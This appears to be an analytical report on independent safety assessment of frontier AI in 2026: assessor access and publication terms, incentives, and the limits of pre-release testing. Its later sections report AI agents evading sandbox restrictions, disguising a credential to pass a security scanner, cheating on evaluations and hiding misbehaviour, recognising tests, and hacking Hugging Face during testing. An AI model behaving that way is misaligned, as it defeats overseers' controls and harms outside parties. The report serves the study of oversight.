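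A developer's control over publication ranges from vetoing the whole report to removing a few details. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts evaluators depends on what counts as confidential. A report's conclusion may still be well supported without the size of a training run, but readers can't check the conclusion if the developer removes the evidence for it.

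Readers benefit from knowing when a public report leaves something out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could undermine the company's work. METR then published a review that described Anthropic's argument and discussed the redactions in the public version.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

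Embedded assessment was very new when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first case to March, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

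Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations with assessors told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible with some assessors by 8 October.

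Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

Anthropic published METR's terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table compares these arrangements, with dashes marking terms that remain unclear.

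| Assessor and developer | Duration | Payment | Access | Staff interviews | Redaction | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic | Ongoing | Nonprofits to use their own funds | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, with some exclusions | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague | Narrow categories, no veto | METR may dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio, Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | — | Limited to a narrow task | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
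| Accenture, Anthropic | — | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | — | Fewer publication rights than METR | — |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Four months | — | Agreed models, periods and questions | Approved staff | Confidential evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | — |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | — | — | Training runs and the inner workings of models | — | — | — |
| METR, OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | — | Versions of the model, outputs and monitoring records from that run | — | — | — |
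| Transluce, OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected tests | Approved researchers | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of rights that Anthropic gives outside assessors. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. The highest tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR was the only assessor in it.

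The six METR employees at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as the assessors may also work with other companies, but tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The embedded team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

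Anthropic can insist on redactions only in categories that the two sides defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it may say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, but readers still can't tell which side is right in a dispute.

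SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. One reason to build trust in stages is that a new assessor might mishandle secrets. But during the trial period, SecureBio has to criticise a company that controls both the publication of its review and whether it moves to a higher tier.

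### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will work at OpenAI's offices and review the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. They can see models' unedited reasoning, transcripts from earlier tests and training, and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether they get any further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised.

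The agreement covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive answers from a released model and 40% from an internal one. It could publish only the first figure. Anyone can test a released model, so the restriction hides the evidence that outsiders can't gather themselves.

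Transluce will give its complete report, including unpublished results, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. These arrangements help the public only if the committee acts on what it reads. Transluce also promises to report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

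Apollo Research is sending six staff to OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control, and whether the company would notice. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the staff can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, within limits agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it would be technically difficult.

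According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also makes it hard to publish the things that interviews are best at revealing. If an engineer said that a manager had told the team to skip a test, there might be no document to prove it, and Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed an accusation against itself.

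Employees also have to be on an approved list before they can speak freely to Apollo's team. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

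METR has considerable freedom within a narrow subject in its work at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. It also agreed in outline to let METR test its monitoring systems, though the two were still discussing the scope.

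Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

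Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has set different terms for each. The magazine discloses in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The objection is strongest for the interviews and the ban on results about internal models. It is weaker for METR's choice of priorities, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable.

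### What the terms leave out

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that anyone planning an embedded assessment has to answer: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them, what they publish and where they take serious concerns. For some of these questions, the paper's options run from weak to strong. For instance, assessors could publish nothing about the review, a detailed report, or something in between.

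They recommend continuous assessment, because a developer's systems change too quickly for occasional visits to remain informative. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and keep editorial control. The developer should explain any refusal of access. One senior employee at the developer should be responsible for responding, and the board or another oversight body should hear about serious problems that the company doesn't resolve. The developer should then publish a plan saying which recommendations it will adopt.

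METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest. It is supposed to continue indefinitely, METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Charnock and colleagues would accept arrangements like Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks only as a temporary substitute, and only with repeat visits and extra investigations after serious incidents. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access but has not settled the details.

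Transluce's route to the Safety and Security Committee meets the paper's recommendation on escalation better than METR's right to complain in public does. A public complaint may embarrass a company, but it doesn't oblige any particular person to respond. Charnock and colleagues would eventually also want the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association for organisations that assess AI, has a more modest standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Readers will be able to see the limits and compare them with those on other assessments, though the standard doesn't give Transluce any more access. On 14 October, METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely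 publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

OpenAI's terms fall furthest short on private interviews. Employees have little reason to volunteer something embarrassing when they know that the company chose the interviewees and must confirm what they say before publication.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff at OpenAI had another reason to be careful. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed three researchers. Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment, which aims to make models act as people intend, and Tomek Korbak worked on safety.

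OpenAI fired three safety researchers and says an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the company accused them of mishandling information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not named the organisation or said what the material was.

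CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak instead believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The three published an open letter to OpenAI's board and advisory bodies, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

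OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. They also said many OpenAI researchers work with outside safety organisations without difficulty.

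The two accounts are partly compatible. If the researchers gave confidential material to an assessor without permission, OpenAI could truthfully cite its policy and the researchers their contact with assessors. The two sides would then disagree about whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI enforced it evenly. It would help to know whether employees who shared similar material with other outsiders, such as suppliers or business partners, also lost their jobs. OpenAI says it prefers to keep employment matters private, and the researchers may not be free to describe the material, so the public can't settle the question.

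Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make assessments less informative, because an employee who isn't sure what she may tell an outsider will probably say less than the rules permit. Anthropic has told its staff that, apart from the excluded categories, they may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI's approved list also makes the rules clearer, but it protects only the people on it.

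### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. An embedded assessor may see how a company trains its models, which would be valuable information for competitors. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two developers at once. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they may take off site, and requiring a cooling-off period before they change employers.

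Staff may not speak candidly to assessors when the company has sent a colleague to supervise. Barring assessors from moving between developers also makes it harder for them to compare companies, which is one of the main advantages of using outsiders. Limits on copying or removing files would do less damage to the assessment.

Assessors' security is a legitimate worry. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, so the theft was less serious than if it had been for unreleased ones. But an assessor that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and a small nonprofit can't match a large company's spending on security. Embedded assessment, in which assessors work on the developer's premises and computers, reduces this danger, so it should allow developers to show outsiders more than they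 would send them.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because they are often also evidence about risk. Knowing how much computing power went into a model would help a competitor, but it would also help an assessor judge how fast dangerous abilities are growing. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for redacting much of METR's evidence on the speed of its research. An assessor can read such figures privately and publish only a conclusion, but readers then depend entirely on the assessor's judgement and honesty.

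OpenAI also argues that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The argument was fair in September, but by the time OpenAI announced its terms, METR had published detailed proposals and Anthropic had already granted broader access. The lack of a settled standard is a better reason for a trial period than for any particular restriction, such as the ban on publishing results about internal models.

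OpenAI had set out its own principles on 22 September. They include time for the company to fix problems before assessors' findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). If an assessor discovers a way around a model's safeguards, a delay prevents attackers from using it before the company fixes it. That reason doesn't apply if an assessor finds that managers ignored a warning, and a long delay would then mainly protect the company.

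### What assessors stand to gain

Assessors would have interests of their own even if developers paid them nothing. Most are nonprofits that depend on donors. A donor who is worried about AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one, so donations can bias an assessor towards alarm, the opposite of the bias from a developer's fee. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could instead bias the assessor towards reassurance. Readers can allow for these biases only if assessors disclose who funds them.

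Free computing is also valuable to assessors because it lets them take on work they otherwise couldn't afford, and the developer can withdraw it. METR acknowledged in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that AI companies had given it computing credits and non-public access. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. This support doesn't increase anyone's salary, though, and it would be wasteful for a nonprofit to raise millions of dollars to run a developer's model on the developer's own machines.

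Future access is probably the more important incentive. Transluce hopes that its pilot will lead to a larger programme of embedded work with AI developers. Its staff may want to tell the truth and still feel that a harsh first report would end the programme before it had done much good. An assessor in this position could soften the wording of its report without changing any results.

Individual assessors also have careers to consider. AI developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so an assessor may have former colleagues at the company and may hope to work there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures among its protocols. These rules can address a pending job offer or a shareholding, but not a general wish to remain employable in a small industry.

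Such incentives don't always stop an assessor from criticizing a developer. While its team still depended on Anthropic for access, METR published a finding that the company had understated how much its research had accelerated. METR was already well known, and Anthropic would have attracted attention by ending the arrangement. A newer assessor with one large client would take a greater risk by publishing such criticism.

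### Pooled funding and random assignment

The Gujarat experiment suggests that an auditor's income should not depend on the company being audited. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for licensed verifiers, which would remove that dependence because an assessor who criticised one developer would not lose the fee for the next job. A voluntary fund would be weaker, because a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing.

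The fund could pay for computing and security as well as fees, which would reduce two of assessors' other reasons to rely on a developer's goodwill. It would not stop a consultancy from doing other business with a developer, so a rule against such business would still be necessary. That rule would exclude some large firms that have the staff to do the work.

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors is harder to copy for AI models. Gujarat had hundreds of industrial plants that needed similar measurements and many firms able to make them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and assessors have different skills, so random assignment might send virologists to examine a monitoring system. It would also waste what an assessor had already learned about a company whenever the next assessment went to someone else.

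Even with only two or three assessors qualified for each kind of work, an administrator could draw lots among them, or choose one and replace it after a few years. Either method would stop a developer from picking the assessor it expected to be most lenient. If only one assessor were qualified, the developer would also have no choice, but there would be no competitor to check the assessor's work.

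The repeat measurements may be the easiest part of the experiment to adapt. A second team could re-examine a random sample of the first team's findings, using the same confidential evidence. Suppose it had a 20% chance of rechecking each finding and always recognised one that the first team had softened. A team that softened one finding would have a 20% chance of being caught, and a team that softened five would have a 67% chance. But the two teams would sometimes disagree for honest reasons, so the administrator should check whether the first team's version is usually the one that favours the developer.

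These changes would affect who pays and chooses the assessor, but the developer could still withhold documents, limit interviews or redact evidence. The researchers in Gujarat could send technicians back to a factory's chimney because they had the regulator's support. An AI assessor needs a similar right to repeat an inspection. A developer can grant that right by contract but later decline to renew it. A law could make it permanent, and the Illinois audit rules will partly do so from 2028.

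## Whether any assessment before release can foresee the risks

The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke already leaving a chimney. Someone who tests an AI model before release has to estimate harm that may happen months later, when people use the model in ways nobody tried and with software that didn't exist during the test. Sceptics therefore think who runs the test matters less than most reformers suppose. An independent assessor with full access would face much the same difficulty as the developer.

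This view is consistent with developers continuing to test. In its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR accepted that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model through its developer's own service. It called the tests probably necessary but not sufficient, and wanted more attention to the rest of a model's lifecycle.

### Dangers missing from the tests

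In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's account, reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI had told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for participants to post to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment and then posted to GitHub. In another task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and openly stated that purpose.

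OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. Tests written for shorter tasks give a model less time to search for weaknesses, and the company also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. Its safety controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a forbidden result reached through steps that each looked acceptable.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published that May, had already warned of the danger in general terms. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But a test designer can't work out from that warning which restriction a model will evade, or how. The sceptics' argument is strongest at this level of detail, because a test has to specify a situation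 and there are far more situations than anyone can write down.

### Tools that arrive after the test

What a model can do depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it check its own work. According to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and METR's tests did not cover them. The post's evidence is software engineers' experience, and new models came out in the same months, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

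A modest improvement in tools after a model is assessed can greatly increase how often it completes long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time. If a new harness lets the same model catch half its mistakes, it will get each step right 95% of the time and complete the task about 36% of the time, which is about three times as often as when it was assessed.

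Assessors can allow for this by treating a model as more capable than its score suggests. They have to guess how large the allowance should be, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to guess low. Even the most careful elicitation can use only the tools that exist at the time.

### Tests that stop measuring

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

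Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that are long enough for the best models to fail. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within months, the larger set was not enough for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

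METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
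|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats exploiting a bug in the test as evidence of skill at the task. Leaving them out removes many of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

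METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to judge an ordinary new model, but the trend is least useful for judging a model that departs from it, and developers most need warning about such models.

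In early 2026, a METR staff member predicted in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the organisation might struggle to write software tasks that could measure AI agents through the end of the year. The prediction was close. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on 20 November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

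METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still fail tasks like these, but a person has to judge the answers, which is slower and more open to dispute than checking them with a program.

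Test results can also make models look more capable than they are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and that real work is much messier. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give him some support. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, was 11 hours. Some gap is expected because the two sets of tasks differ, but this one is large enough to show that a time horizon poorly predicts what a model will do in a particular workplace.

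If tests exaggerate ability, as Naam argues, some models are safer than their scores imply. But an assessor can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because performance varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. An assessor therefore can't learn much from an average score about the one ability that might be dangerous.

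### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research (2025) saw evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Researchers can count only the cases they detect, such as when a model mentions in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial, so the real rate may have been higher.

Tests would still be useful if a model recognised 20.6% of them. A model might misbehave in 10% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognised 20.6% of tests, assessors would see misbehaviour in about 7.9% of them and would know they had a problem. If it recognised 95%, they would see misbehaviour in 0.5% and might approve the model. The average could also understate how often models recognise tests for the worst behaviour, because a dramatic scenario that tempts a model to do something terrible is probably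 easier to recognise than a routine one.

Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote of AI models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about how models behave in other settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that today's models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal beyond the task. If he is right, models' awareness of being tested currently makes tests less accurate but does not mean that the models are hiding a plan.

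METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make even a good result hard to interpret. The model misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could mean either that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had become better at hiding it. METR said assessors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which had happened, and a traditional evaluation before release does not provide that access.

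### Users the testers did not imagine

Most testers are adults with technical jobs, but many users are not. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers evaluate general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult. They cite a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in December 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult tester would probably have dismissed the suggestion, but a child might have followed it. Older people may be more easily misled by a confident answer, and many make large financial and medical decisions.

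Other harms build up too slowly for a short test to reveal. Williams and Scurrell discuss allegations that AI companions have encouraged teenagers to become dependent on them and discouraged the teenagers from seeking help. A tester who read replies one at a time could find none of them alarming and still miss their effect on a lonely fifteen-year-old over several months.

Tests before release can also miss rare failures that will happen often once many people use the model. If a model fails badly in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failure at all. After release, at 10 million conversations a day, the same model would fail badly about 100 times a day. The developer could run a larger test, but its invented conversations would still have to resemble those of people in real distress.

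Williams and Scurrell also cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to report harm and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. The increase is weak evidence that assessments are getting worse, since far more people used AI in 2025 than in 2023 and journalists paid it more attention. But the incidents do show that serious problems still reach the public despite whatever testing companies do.

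### Harm before release

Checking cars and medicines before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger people after they go on sale. METR argues that a powerful AI model can be dangerous as soon as it exists. A thief can steal it, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself can act against its developer's intentions during training or internal use. If the developer has kept the model secret, the public bears these risks without knowing about or agreeing to them.

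The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Deciding not to release the research model would not have protected Hugging Face, because the damage happened during testing.

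In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. An evaluation of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack something, so this danger increases as models improve. More effort at elicitation also increases it unless the test environment is secure.

### Which failures a better test could have caught

Testers could easily have included a ten-year-old's question about a plug, a task lasting several hours, or a check for sycophancy before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. In each case they lacked a particular test, which someone with different experience might have suggested. These cases support using more varied assessors and giving them more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

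The Hugging Face attack was partly foreseeable. METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in tests and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. The next day, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to the company's agents and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. Axios reports that in one training run, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. Assessors who looked for this pattern during training could have warned that agents might attack anything that kept them from a solution. They probably could not have predicted which company the agents would attack, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

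Hindsight makes such failures look easier to test for than they were. After an accident, anyone can describe the test that would have revealed the flaw, but beforehand that test was one of thousands a developer might have run, most of which would have found nothing.

No test could have measured the effect of a harness that nobody had built yet. Assessors also can't observe before release how attackers will adapt to a model's safeguards, and they would have to wait a year to see how a year of daily conversations affects a teenager. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. A developer can test a model against known attacks of this kind, but attackers have a strong incentive to look for new ones.

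The risk of theft depends on the company's security, not on how the model answers questions. Testing a model for longer doesn't protect it from theft, and keeping it unreleased removes only some of the danger. METR points out that a company can end public access to a model or stop using it internally, but the stored model remains a risk for as long as someone could steal it.

### Assessing earlier and more often

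Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that governments struggle to regulate a risk that doesn't exist yet, but that by the time experts understand it well, it may already be too high. He thinks people should at least stop assuming that AI has stable limits, since many confident claims about what it could not do soon proved false.

One response is to assess risks earlier. METR recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building models their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous abilities before many employees use the model. An early assessment could have led OpenAI to restrict the long-running model's access from the start. It would also have required the company to secure the place where it ran its most dangerous tests.

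Forecasts are unreliable, as biology experts' large errors about AI have shown. Developers also can't rely on the size of a training run to tell when a model needs closer examination. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that AI systems improved greatly in 2025 largely without bigger training runs. The best systems correctly answered about 5% of a very hard set of expert questions at the start of the year and about 25% by October. METR has been trying to improve prediction, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it planned to look for better early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

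Developers can also reassess their models at fixed intervals. Bengio and colleagues updated the International AI Safety Report after nine months because they thought an annual report could not keep up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow nearly threefold in six months and eightfold in a year. In OpenAI's figures for its own research, agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so a conclusion drawn in March about how much AI could contribute to research was out of date seven months later.

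Reviewing models on a fixed schedule stops the developer from putting off an awkward review by claiming that nothing important has changed. But the interval can be too long. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* points out that if AI speeds up AI research, developers will have less time to check each new model before it starts helping to build the next. A sensible rule would require a review every few months and another whenever the developer adds an important tool, loosens a safeguard or has a serious incident.

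### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

A staged release gives a model to a few users first and to more people if nothing serious goes wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. This limited how many people could misuse the model while OpenAI watched how it performed.

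The first users are seldom typical, though. Trusted partners are unlikely to include teenagers, people in a mental health crisis or criminals, so a preview with few problems is poor evidence about any of these groups. A small preview, like a small test, will also miss rare failures because it covers too few uses. Developers would learn more if they widened access in several steps and decided beforehand what they would have to see at each step before continuing.

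Monitoring has to detect the harms that the tests missed. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI chose the situations and graded the outcome. It also acknowledges that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay.

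A monitor protects only the activities it covers, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Many companies that build products with AI monitor even less. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI they had deployed. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because a person or program examines what they write.

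Incident reports let companies learn from one another's accidents. Anthropic and Meta spoke publicly about break-ins by their own models only after the Hugging Face attack had become news, which suggests that voluntary reporting is slow. METR wants developers to disclose how they handle dangerous capabilities, including those of unreleased models, and to give whistleblowers much stronger protection. But a company that expects each report to lead to a lawsuit will be tempted to define incidents narrowly.

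### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment, and the objection

Drawing on its experience with its long-running model, OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that test conditions never perfectly match real use. It concludes that a developer should first deploy a model to a few people, watch it closely, pause when something goes wrong, and turn each failure into a new test before widening access. OpenAI followed these steps and reports that as the model improved on the tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. The company also reports seeing no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

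This argument works well for problems that are small, visible and reversible. Developers who waited for perfect tests would only discover later what they had overlooked, when the model might have many more users. Limited internal use also puts the first risks on the developer's own staff, who know they are using an experimental system.

Other people can still be affected. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had posted to GitHub without permission, but participants in the public benchmark had already seen them, and several later records built on them. That did no obvious harm, and even helped the participants. If the model had published stolen passwords or instructions for a weapon, withdrawing the post would also have been too late. Gradual deployment can't be the main protection against a danger that might be catastrophic the first time it occurs, so developers have to rely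 on tests and caution beforehand, however imperfect.

Critics also object that the public has not agreed to take part in the experiment. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, someone whose company is attacked by an AI agent has not given consent. People other than the manufacturer can also stop a drug trial, whereas the AI developer decides when to pause and when to resume. OpenAI could answer that every new technology reveals some of its faults in use, but this answer is more persuasive when outsiders can see those faults too.

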